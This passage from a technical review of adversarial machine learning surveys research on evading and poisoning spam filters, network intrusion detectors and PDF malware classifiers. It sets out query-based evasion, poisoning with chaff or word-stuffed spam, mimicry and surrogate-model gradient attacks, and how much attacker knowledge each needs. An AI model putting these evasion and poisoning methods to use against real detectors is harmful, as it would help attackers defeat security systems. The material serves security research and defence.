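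The quick version of the attack stops when it has found enough good words. A more thorough version also looks for the strongest ones by testing them against spammy words. If the barely-spam message gets through with both a spammy word and a good word added, the good word must outweigh the spammy one. Lowd and Meek reported the number of words needed by each attack, with the queries spent finding them:

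| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 words (0 queries) | 149 words (0 queries) |
| First good words found | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The maximum entropy filter takes more words to evade than naive Bayes when the spammer guesses words from the best available source, but only about a third as many as naive Bayes when the spammer can test the filter. It gives large weights to more words, but a spammer can exploit them only after learning which words they are. A designer comparing how hard the two filters are to evade therefore has to decide first whether spammers will be able to test them.

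Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spam messages delivered, while 10,000 could be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

Defenders can try to cut off the feedback. Graham-Cumming points out that an active attack fails if the spammer gets no delivery failure notices, server errors or web bug signals. Blocking feedback works better for a personal filter than for a public email service, where the spammer can open an account. Lowd and Meek considered having the filter misclassify some messages at random. They doubted that this would help, since a spammer can average out the errors by sending more test messages, and the errors would also hurt ordinary users.

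Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In one test, a spammer added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 good words to each message until it got through. The list of strongest words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before it. But the paper doesn't describe the spammer querying the retrained filters for new words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a filter could be retrained faster than spammers could find another list.

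### Evading a filter without reconstructing it

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker first recovers the classifier's weights and then uses them to plan the attack. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the attacker can evade the classifier without recovering its weights, and that this works for a much wider range of classifiers. The paper renamed the problem near-optimal evasion because the attacker no longer had to reverse engineer the classifier.

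A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a solid ball but not a doughnut. Nelson and colleagues call a classifier convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex set. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing because a straight boundary leaves a convex set on each side. Some anomaly detectors are too, such as one that passes only inputs inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

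Their simplest method applies when the blocked set is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. Take a detector with two features, an attack input that it blocks, and a cost limit of 2. The attacker makes four queries, each raising or lowering one feature as far as the limit allows. These four inputs are the corners of a diamond around the original attack, and the diamond contains every change that costs 2 or less. If the detector blocks all four corners, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, because the blocked set is convex, so any working attack must cost more than 2. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a working attack and can try a lower limit.

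Suppose the attacker already knows that a budget of 1 is too small and that one corner gets through at 4. The attacker next tries 2, the geometric mean of 1 and 4, and the detector blocks all four corners, so any successful attack needs a budget above 2. At 2.83, the geometric mean of 2 and 4, one corner gets through. This attack is within 42% of the minimum, and further rounds would narrow the gap. The attacker never has to retest a direction that fails at a budget where another succeeds, because convexity rules out success in that direction at any lower budget.

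With D features, each round takes at most 2D queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer 2012 journal paper by Nelson and colleagues, gives a refined version that needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method even for linear classifiers. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries.

By contrast, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a general convex set can grow exponentially with D. The attacker avoids this because finding one low-cost attack doesn't require knowing most of the boundary. In the two-feature example, the attacker learns almost nothing about how the detector classifies higher-cost inputs that combine both changes.

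The problem is harder when the inputs that the classifier passes form the convex set. The diamond can then touch that set in the middle of an edge, while the classifier blocks all four corners. In Nelson and colleagues' method, the attacker takes a random walk through the inputs that pass, gradually cutting away those that differ most from the one he wants to send. The number of queries is still polynomial, but it grows roughly as D⁵. For 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵, more queries than any spammer could send.

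How the attacker measures the size of a change can matter even more, making evasion easy or practically impossible for an attacker with the same knowledge and access to the classifier. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance instead of a sum of changes. For 100 features, the paper's lower bound implies that guaranteeing an attack within 10% of the minimum distance takes more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case.

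Because these results assume continuous features, they also don't settle the case of ordinary word-based spam filters. *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists Lowd and Meek's factor of two as the only known result for linear filters with Boolean features.

Nelson and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the training data, the learning algorithm or the parameters, and relies on the classifier's responses to queries instead. But the attacker still has to know the features and be able to submit any combination of their values, which Nelson and colleagues name as one of the obstacles to using their algorithms in practice. A spammer may know only some of the features, and has to find a real email to match each feature vector the algorithm generates. The queries may also expose the spammer, because they are all variations on the message the spammer wants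 to send.

All of these attacks use only labels. An attacker who sees scores needs far fewer queries. Nelson and colleagues note that D + 1 queries are then enough to recover a linear classifier. For the toy filter, that means five messages. If the filter reports its score with the threshold already subtracted, an empty message scores −1.2, which reveals the threshold. The other four messages contain one word each and reveal the weights. The spammer can then plan every attack without sending another query.

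## Listing the components of knowledge

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper can read the filter's weights, while the one in Lowd and Meek's paper knows only the features and the kind of filter, and has to send test messages. Each paper described its attacker in its own terms, so readers had no common scheme for comparing the two. In the same years, a group at the University of California, Berkeley developed a general classification of attacks on learning systems. Other researchers built on it, but it didn't sort attackers by what they know.

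### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sort attacks along three axes:

| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Influence | Causative attacks corrupt the training data; exploratory attacks leave training alone |
| Security violation | Integrity attacks get harmful inputs through; availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable |
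| Specificity | Targeted attacks concern one input or a few; indiscriminate attacks concern a broad class |

Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack. Evading a spam filter is an exploratory integrity attack, which can be targeted or indiscriminate. A 2011 paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, adds a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.

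None of the axes describes what the attacker knows, so a spammer who reads the classifier's weights and adds the 20 words that best evade it belongs to the same class as one who adds random words.

The group discussed the attacker's knowledge elsewhere. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, an assumption they called standard security practice. They thought that hiding the features might be realistic for a system with few deployments. They were less sure about hiding the training data, because anyone familiar with the problem already knows some of what the data contain.

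They also noticed that one kind of knowledge can make another more useful. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the classifier draws might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. Lowd and Meek's methods for linear filters depend on this kind of knowledge.

The 2006 paper ends with open questions, including whether full knowledge makes every exploratory attack trivial and which attacks are possible with no knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues' results had already suggested that full knowledge does not make every such attack trivial, since their fully informed spammer could not disguise every message with synonyms alone.

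In *The security of machine learning* (2010), the fuller version of the taxonomy, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues put knowledge under the attacker's capabilities. They assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training data, preferring to err towards overestimating the attacker. In discussing defences, they consider how a designer can make evasion harder through the training data, the features, the range of classifiers the algorithm can choose from, and the feedback the attacker receives. This list is close to the one Biggio, Fumera and Roli later drew up, but is written from the defender's side.

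Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, asked whether any of this information could work like a cryptographic key, which keeps a good cipher secure even if everything else about it is public. Barreno thought that hiding the training data or the features would almost certainly hinder an attacker somewhat, but left open whether it could make the attack prohibitively difficult.

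### Algorithm, features and data

Huang and colleagues cover the attacker's knowledge under a separate heading in their discussion of poisoning, and divide it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data.

They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. The algorithms in their case studies were public, and anyone could download the spam filter's source code. They knew of no strong guarantees that adding a secret random element, such as a random starting point for training, would help. Many starting points may lead to the same classifier.

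The features are easier to hide in principle, especially if the designer built them for one problem. But many systems use the same standard features, such as single words for sorting documents, and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones.

Huang and colleagues find it more reasonable to assume that the data are secret, because many organisations already protect their users' data for other reasons. These data include the training data and the evaluation data, which are the inputs the classifier will label in use. An attacker may still know some of the data. A spammer knows what spam they have sent to a filter, an insider may see much more, and anyone can find out which words are common in email.

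This list omits the classifier's parameters. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who fully knows the algorithm, features and data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, including its parameters. However, an attacker can also know the parameters without the data, as with SpamAssassin, which publishes its scores.

### Guessing the words in an email

Huang and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure how much each kind of information helps an attacker. The Berkeley group had already done this in two studies of poisoning.

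*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker wants the filter to block a legitimate email that the victim hasn't received yet, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. To do this, the attacker sends the victim spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor's products. The victim's filter trains on these messages as spam and then counts those words as evidence of spam.

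SpamBayes starts by giving each word w a raw score:

P(w) = s / (s + h).

Here s is the share of the spam in the training data that contains the word, and h is the share of the legitimate email that contains it. Suppose there are 2,500 emails of each kind, and a product's name appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam. Training on 300 attack emails that contain the name raises its score from 0 to 0.96. Words the attacker fails to guess become slightly less suspicious, because the total amount of spam has grown. For example, the score of a word that appears in ten emails of each kind drops from 0.50 to 0.47. A correct guess gains the attacker much more than a missed word loses, so the attacker doesn't need to guess most of the email.

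SpamBayes then smooths these scores and combines those of at most 150 words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message as legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a list giving each word's probability of appearing in the victim's next email. An attacker who has seen the email assigns a probability of 1 to the words in it and 0 to all others. An attacker with almost no information treats every possible email as equally likely. They also simulated attackers between these extremes, who guessed each word of the target email with a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9.

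The test used 20 target emails and an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, with 300 attack emails. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6% of 5,000.) The attack worked better when the attacker guessed more words. Guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets, either to spam or to "unsure".

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. The 2008 paper reports that the filter mislabelled the target 32% of the time with 100 attack emails, an inbox of 5,000 and half the words guessed. Barreno's thesis from the same year reports nearly 100% for the same settings. In the thesis's main test of attacker knowledge, which used an inbox of 10,000, knowing half the words changed the label of every target, and 75% of the targets ended up as spam.

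Nelson and colleagues also tested attackers who knew nothing about any particular email and wanted to make the filter useless. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send emails containing a whole dictionary, which in their test had 98,568 English words. An attacker who also knows how people write online can use the most common words from Usenet, which include slang and misspellings. A list of 90,000 such words caused significantly more errors than the dictionary. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training data, the Usenet list caused the filter to mislabel 36% of legitimate mail.

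Better information made the attack emails shorter as well. In theory, an attacker with no information can do as much damage as any other by including every possible word, but such an email would be impossibly long. Even emails built from the Usenet list are conspicuous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker who knows the target email needs only the words in that email.

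### How much of the network the attacker sees

In the second study, *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined how an attacker could poison a detector that raises an alarm when traffic patterns on a large computer network look abnormal. Huang and colleagues summarise the results.

The detector measures the traffic on each of the network's 54 links. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm for large deviations in other directions. The attacker plans to flood one route through the network with traffic. During the week before the flood, while the detector is collecting training data, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, to that route. After training, the detector treats large swings on this route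 as normal and may miss the flood.

The study compares three attackers:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random.
- A locally informed attacker sees the current volume of traffic at the point where the chaff enters the network.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including all future traffic.

Nobody could have the third attacker's knowledge, and the researchers included this attacker to find the limits of the attack. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. A locally informed attacker who raised average traffic on the links by 10% increased the miss rate to 28%. Huang and colleagues plot the results for the other two attackers but don't give exact numbers.

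The locally informed attacker could also spread the poisoning over several weeks, adding more chaff each week. Increasing the amount by 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took much longer but were harder to notice. The attacker knows the same things in all four versions, which differ only in how patient the attacker is and how much chaff is added.

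In both studies, every attacker knows the algorithm, and attackers differ in how much they know about the data. A scale from uninformed to globally informed works well for describing that difference. But it can't rank a spammer who has the training mail but doesn't know the features against one who knows the features but doesn't have the mail.

### The list of Biggio, Fumera and Roli

As late as 2012, papers stated their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge in prose. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, but concedes that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic.

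Biggio and colleagues proposed a fixed list in a paper that appeared online in 2013 and in print in April 2014. For each attack, the designer states what the attacker knows about:

- (k.i) the data used to train the classifier;
- (k.ii) the features that the classifier measures;
- (k.iii) the learning algorithm and the kind of function it produces, such as a linear one;
- (k.iv) the trained decision function, including parameters such as the weight of each word;
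- (k.v) any feedback that the attacker can get, such as labels for submitted messages.

They justified the list by saying that earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, and mostly in terms of specific applications. This is a little unfair to the Berkeley group, whose experiments had quantified how much of the data an attacker knew. But those experiments didn't separate the parts of the classifier, and Huang and colleagues' three components left out the parameters and feedback. The list came nine years after Lowd and Meek's papers, so it describes early attacks only in hindsight. In its terms, Lowd and Meek's main attacker has (k.ii), the fact that the filter is linear from (k.iii), and labels from (k.v).

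Biggio and colleagues filled in the list for three examples: a spam filter tested on the TREC 2007 emails, a face and fingerprint checker that an impostor attacks with a fake face or fingerprint, and a network intrusion detector that the attacker poisons.

| Component | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k.i) Training data | Irrelevant | Identity of the person to impersonate | Unknown |
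| (k.ii) Features | Known | Known | Known |
| (k.iii) Algorithm and kind of function | Kind of function known | Unknown | Known to learn from normal traffic only |
| (k.iv) Parameters | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| (k.v) Feedback | Irrelevant | None | None |

The impostor knows very little about the classifier, but the example shows that an attacker with enough capability may hardly need to know how it works. Biggio and colleagues considered a system set to accept 90% of genuine users and one impostor in 1,000. At this setting, the system accepted an impostor with a perfect copy of the right person's face about 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect copy may be too pessimistic.

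It also shows a gap in the list. The impostor needs to know whom to impersonate, and Biggio and colleagues put this under training data, where it fits awkwardly. The SpamBayes attacker's knowledge is also hard to place, because that attacker guesses the content of a future email, which isn't part of the classifier or its training data. Huang and colleagues' category of evaluation data covers this, but none of the five entries does.

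Later papers turned four of the five entries into a vector, leaving out feedback. Before describing that vector, we look at how well the entries fit attackers who know only part of a component.

### An open-source filter trained on private mail

Suppose a company installs SpamBayes and trains it on its own email. The attacker knows the learning algorithm because the source code is public. The email is private, but an attacker who has been spamming the company for months wrote some of the training data.

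The feature set is harder to classify because the attacker knows the rule that produces the features but not which words matter. The attacker can see from the code how SpamBayes splits an email into words. But a word has a learned score only if it appeared in the company's mail, and it affects a message only if its score is far enough from neutral. The vocabulary in Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment also came from the training mail, so someone with all their code would not have known it.

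The parameters are partly public too. The attacker can read the default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9, which the company may have changed, but not the scores of the words. For this filter, "known" or "unknown" would poorly describe every entry except the algorithm and perhaps the feedback. "Open source" is also imprecise. SpamAssassin is open source too, but it comes with scores for its tests, so its attacker knows many more of the parameters.

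### A known algorithm with unknown settings

Hyperparameters are numbers that designers choose before training starts. Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector has two. One, ν, limits the share of normal training traffic that the detector may flag as abnormal. The other, γ, determines how similar new traffic must be to a training example to count as normal. A high γ makes the detector fit tightly around individual examples.

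The detector represents each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. The attacker shuffles the bytes of a real intrusion, which makes the packet harmless but leaves the frequencies unchanged. If the detector trains on enough of these packets, it starts to classify the real intrusion as normal. The attacker doesn't need to know either hyperparameter to do this.

However, γ largely determines whether the attack works. The detector did slightly better with γ at 0.5 than at 0.01 when there was no attack, but worse once the attacker's packets made up about 1% of the training data. With γ at 0.01, its performance hardly changed until they made up more than 30%. An attacker who doesn't know γ can therefore carry out the attack but can't tell how many packets it will take.

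It is unclear where in the list γ belongs. The designer sets it before training, which suggests (k.iii), the learning algorithm, but the trained detector also uses it to score each packet, which suggests (k.iv), the decision function and its parameters. ν matters only during training, so it fits better under (k.iii).

Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker with the algorithm, features and data can rebuild the classifier. This works only if knowing the algorithm includes knowing its hyperparameters. The attacker can sometimes work these out. Biggio and colleagues, for example, chose one hyperparameter of the support vector machines in their spam experiment by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and testing on the rest. An attacker with the same mail could repeat the procedure and would probably arrive at a similar value.

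### A secret threshold

Biggio and colleagues list the threshold with the weights under (k.iv). An attacker may know one without the other, for example when a company uses a filter's published scores but picks its own threshold.

Whether an attacker needs to know the threshold depends on the attacker's goal. A spammer who wants the lowest score possible with two changes needs only the toy filter's weights, because the threshold doesn't affect which two changes are best. But a spammer who wants to make as few changes as possible needs the threshold too. Misspelling "free" in "free prize" would be enough if the threshold were 1.6, but not at the actual 1.2. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer also needs the threshold, because he looks for the disguise that takes the least effort.

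In Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment, the attacker is assumed to know the threshold but never uses it. The attacker aims for the lowest score, and the results cover a range of thresholds, so keeping the threshold secret would not have changed them.

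## Limited knowledge: attacking a copy trained on other data

An attacker who can't read a filter's weights can train another filter on similar mail and read its weights instead. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues called this limited knowledge (LK) and measured how much worse the attack works than with perfect knowledge.

Both attackers know the features and the type of classifier. The attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the trained model's parameters. The attacker with limited knowledge knows neither the parameters nor the training data, but can collect surrogate data, which are other examples from the same distribution. For a spam filter, these would be different messages from the same mix of spam and legitimate mail. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on these examples and plans the attack against it. If the real classifier's labels are available, the attacker can submit the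 surrogate examples to it and train the surrogate classifier on the resulting labels.

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) restate the definitions and add that neither attacker has the training data. The important difference between the two is therefore whether they know the trained model.

Suppose a spammer collects mail from another university department and trains a linear filter on the toy filter's four words:

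| Word | Weight in the real filter | Weight in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| free | +2 | +1.5 |
| prize | +1.5 | +2 |
| meeting | −1.5 | −1 |
| thesis | −1 | −1.5 |

The spammer wants to send "free prize" and can make two edits. On the copy, misspelling "prize" lowers the score most, and adding "thesis" is tied for second. With both edits, the message scores 0 on the copy and 1.0 on the real filter, which is still low enough to pass. Because of the copy's errors, the real score is a point higher than a spammer with the real weights could have made it.

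They would have mattered to a spammer who wanted to make as few edits as possible. If the copy's threshold were 1.6, misspelling "prize" would seem to be enough, since the copy gives "free" a score of 1.5. The real filter gives "free" a score of 2 and blocks the message. An attacker working from a copy therefore has good reason to push the score well below the threshold. Biggio (2022) writes in *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples* that this was part of the thinking behind the 2013 attack.

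### Imitating normal behaviour

Intrusion detection researchers had already described attackers who work from an estimate. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The detector records every sequence of six calls made during normal use and treats any other sequence as suspicious. In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges the harmful calls so that the whole series looks normal.

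Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows the detector's algorithm but has to estimate its record of normal behaviour. The attacker does this by examining other machines of the same type and keeping only the behaviour that all of them record. The estimate will leave out some sequences that the target accepts, but this does little harm because the attacker only needs enough acceptable sequences to build one attack. Including a sequence that the target rejects would be worse, because using it could set off the alarm.

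*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to network traffic. A polymorphic attack changes its appearance every time, so no fixed signature matches it. A blending attack also makes each version look like normal traffic. The target was PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and flags packets whose frequencies are too different. The attacker encodes and pads the attack so that its byte frequencies are close to normal.

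This attacker knows which detector the target uses and how the detector learns, but not the profile of normal traffic it has learned. To estimate the profile, the attacker records traffic to the target from a machine it has already taken over. The attacker doesn't know the exact threshold either, and guesses it from the error rates administrators usually accept. *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) makes the same assumptions.

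In the terms of 2013, the attacker in the first paper has limited knowledge, although Fogla and colleagues write in their discussion of defences that the attacker has "complete knowledge of the IDS model" (IDS stands for intrusion detection system). They seem to mean the method of modelling rather than the learned profile, because their proposed defence is to choose at random which pairs of bytes the detector measures.

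They tested the attack on 15 days of web traffic to a university department. The detector was trained on 14 days of traffic, more than 4.3 million packets, and the attacker learned from the remaining day. The attacker's estimate settled after 8 to 14 packets of a given length when the detector counted single bytes, and after 18 to 40 when it counted pairs of bytes. The detector gave the disguised packets higher anomaly scores than the attacker's estimate had predicted, but the scores were still much lower than the threshold that caught every attack from CLET, an existing tool for disguising attacks.

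Fogla and colleagues point out that in theory the attacker needs only one normal packet, because an attack that matched its byte frequencies perfectly would raise an alarm only if the packet itself would. But disguising the attack can be hard even with a good estimate of the profile. Fogla and Lee proved that finding the disguise that best matches a known profile is NP-complete, though they also found fast ways to approximate it.

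### Searching for the lowest score

PAYL learns only from normal traffic, so the attacker needs only normal examples. A typical spam filter or PDF detector learns from both legitimate and malicious examples, and so does the attacker's copy. The copy provides an estimated score, ĝ(x), which Biggio and colleagues use in place of the real score g(x). Starting from a malicious input x₀, their attacker looks for the input x that will

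minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures the distance between the two inputs, and d_max is the largest change allowed. An attacker with perfect knowledge solves the same problem with g instead of ĝ.

For a linear classifier, the attacker ranks features by weight, as described earlier. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, so they used gradient descent, which requires only that the classifier's score change smoothly with the input.

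The gradient lists how quickly the score changes as each feature increases. The attacker calculates it for the current input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. If a step exceeds the limit on changes, the attacker moves the input back to that limit. The search ends when another step would barely lower the score. Keyword counts can't change by fractions, so the attacker changes the count that best fits the gradient.

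The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, while the gradient of a nonlinear classifier varies from one input to the next. An attacker who follows a nonlinear classifier's gradient to lower the score may get stuck at a point that the classifier still labels as malicious but where no small change lowers the score further.

### Why it helps to resemble legitimate files

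To avoid such dead ends, Biggio and colleagues added a second term, so that the attacker will

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum covers n legitimate examples xᵢ that the attacker has. The function k is 1 when x equals an example and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by h. The sum is therefore large where legitimate examples are common. The number λ determines how much the sum counts relative to the score, and setting λ to 0 removes the term. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component.

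In their PDF experiment, λ was 500, h was 10 and n was at most 50. With n at 50, a legitimate file identical to the attacker's would lower the total by 10. One that differed by ten keywords would lower it by 3.7, and one that differed by 50 by less than 0.1. The attacker is therefore drawn mainly towards legitimate files already fairly similar to its own.

The term is useful when the score is flat, because the gradient then gives the attacker no direction to follow. One of the classifiers in the experiment was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples:

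g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

In this formula, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the example's weight, and b is a constant. If γ is 1, the similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from all the examples, the score stays almost exactly b whichever way the attacker moves. If b is positive, the classifier treats everything in that region as malicious, and an attacker who has only moved away from the malicious examples gets stuck there.

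The neural networks in the experiment also have flat regions, in their case because the last step squeezes the score g into the range from 0 to 1. This puts the factor g(1 − g) in the gradient, which is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. The search can therefore stall at the start if the network gives the malicious file a score close to 1.

The mimicry term also protects the attacker from errors in the copy. Neither classifier has much evidence about inputs unlike its training data, so the copy may give such an input a low score when the real classifier gives it a high one. The two are more likely to agree where legitimate examples are common, since both were probably trained on such examples.

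Moving towards legitimate examples is usually not the quickest way to lower the score, so an attacker who imitates them may need more changes. The attacker may also overlook a successful attack that looks like neither class. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this by altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier took it for a 7. Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the result hardly looked like a 7. Adding the term slowed the fall and made the image look like a mixture of the two digits.

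### The attack on PDF detectors

For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a malware collection, and 500 harmless ones from the web. They randomly split the files into training and test halves, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, each capped at 100. The attacker could only raise these counts, adding at most 50 keywords in total.

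The attacker with limited knowledge trained each copy on 100 files, compared with the target's 500, and labelled them with the target's predictions. The copies' settings didn't always match the target's. For example, all the linear copies set C, which determines how heavily training penalises errors on the training examples, to 100, while some of the targets used 1, so the attack didn't depend on knowing the target's C.

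The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. A test half contained only about 250 harmless files, so this amounts to roughly one file. They then measured how many malicious files got through as the attacker added more keywords:

| Detector | Attack on the score alone | Effect of adding the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Almost always succeeded with 5 to 10 additions | Less successful with either kind of knowledge |
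| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | Needed more additions than the linear one | Much more successful with perfect knowledge; no significant gain with limited knowledge |
| Neural network | Least successful, because the search often stalled | Much more successful with either kind of knowledge |

When attackers used the score alone, those with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than those with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues concluded that a skilled attacker may need only a small set of examples to evade a detector reliably.

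Even with perfect knowledge of a nonlinear classifier, an attacker may not find the worst-case attack. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines, but adding the mimicry term to the attack made them far easier to evade, without giving the attacker any more information about the network. A designer who tested only the attack without that term would have overestimated the network's security. An attacker who knew the network could also have used the score before the final squeezing step, which ranks inputs in the same order but lacks the factor that shrinks the gradient.

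Biggio later recommended an alternative to the mimicry term, taken from Zhang and colleagues, in which the search starts from a legitimate example instead of a malicious one. This has much the same effect without the attacker having to estimate where legitimate examples are common.

### How limited was the attacker's knowledge?

The copies may have worked so well against the linear detector because they only had to identify one keyword that is common in harmless files and rare in malicious ones. With a linear score, the attacker keeps adding the keyword that counts most strongly towards a legitimate verdict, and moves on to the next only when the first reaches its cap of 100. An attack with five to ten additions would normally use a single keyword, so a copy that identified a suitable one could get most of its weights wrong and still be useful.

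Not knowing the weights may hinder attackers much more when they have to make many different changes. In the 2010 test on a spam filter with word features, scrambling the word ranking roughly tripled the number of changes needed. If a PDF detector had recorded only whether each keyword was present, the attacker would also have had to find several useful keywords, since adding the same one again would have had no effect.

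The surrogate data were also unusually good, because each copy's 100 files came from the test half of the same 1,000 files that supplied the target's training data. This fits the definition of limited knowledge, which requires data from the same distribution, but real attackers can't be sure theirs do. They might have older malware, or harmless files from a different kind of organisation. The malicious files used to measure evasion also came from the test half, and Biggio and colleagues don't mention keeping them out of the copies' training data.

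The attacker also had the exact list of keywords used as features. The researchers took these keywords from the target's training files, so the list contained information about data the attacker supposedly didn't have. A real attacker who knew the method for choosing keywords could apply it to other files, but might get a somewhat different list.

By contrast, the target's labels barely helped the attacker. Copies trained on the files' true labels gave similar results, because the targets had labelled almost all of these files correctly. But Biggio and colleagues warn in their 2014 chapter that a copy trained on true labels may be a poor approximation of a target that makes many mistakes. An attacker could also choose more informative files to submit. The 2013 paper suggests using the query methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues to build a small but representative set.

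### Why attacks carry over from a copy

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) tested surrogate classifiers under stricter conditions, where the attacker knows the features but not the type of classifier, and can't query it. In one experiment, the target learned to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s using 5,900 images, and the copy learned from 5,900 different images with their true labels. The attacker had much more data than in the PDF experiment, and that data still came from the same collection as the target's.

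They also explained mathematically what makes a good copy. Suppose the attacker can change an input by a small total distance ε, measured in a straight line. An attacker who knows the target moves along the target's gradient, while one with a copy moves along the copy's gradient. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the copy achieves a fraction

cos θ = (∇ĝ · ∇g) / (‖∇ĝ‖ ‖∇g‖)

of the reduction in score that perfect knowledge would achieve. In the toy example, the gradients are the two columns of weights. The cosine is 9/9.5, or about 0.95, so the copy would lose the spammer only 5% if the features could take any value. It does worse with whole words because the spammer has to choose between them.

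A copy can therefore give different scores from the target, or even different labels, and still be a good guide to which changes will help an attacker evade it. A copy can also label every file correctly but have gradients that point the wrong way, because many different boundaries can separate the same examples.

Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better copies. A complex model fits the details of its own training sample, so its score can have dips that would disappear if it trained on another sample. An attack that lands in one of these dips may fail against the real classifier. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues set C to 100 so that their copies would match the target's labels closely, but a high C tends to make a model more complex. A lower value might have made their limited-knowledge attacks more successful.

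The other main influence on the attack's success is how steeply the target's score changes in response to small changes in the input. A classifier with a steeper score is easier to evade, whichever copy the attacker uses. Designers can reduce this steepness with stronger regularisation, which helps against attackers with either perfect or limited knowledge.

Every version of this attack assumes that the attacker knows the features. Biggio and colleagues defend this in the 2014 chapter by appealing to security by design. Assuming this is a sensible precaution when testing a detector, but these experiments therefore can't show how much protection a designer gains by hiding the features.

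## Which knowledge helps most: the PDFrate experiments

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, the online PDF detector, to test how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. PDFrate's designers had published a lot about the system, so the two researchers could simulate attackers who had and hadn't found this material.

### Three components, each known well or badly

They divide a detector into its feature set (F), its training data (T) and its classifier (C), meaning the learning algorithm and its settings. An attacker's knowledge of each is either high or low, which gives eight scenarios. Each scenario is named for the components the attacker knows well. In FT, for example, the attacker knows the features and the training data but not the classifier. In O, the attacker knows little about any of the three.

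Šrndić and Laskov call knowledge high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete, and they admit they have no strict criteria. This makes the labels a little circular when the question is how much advantage each kind of knowledge gives.

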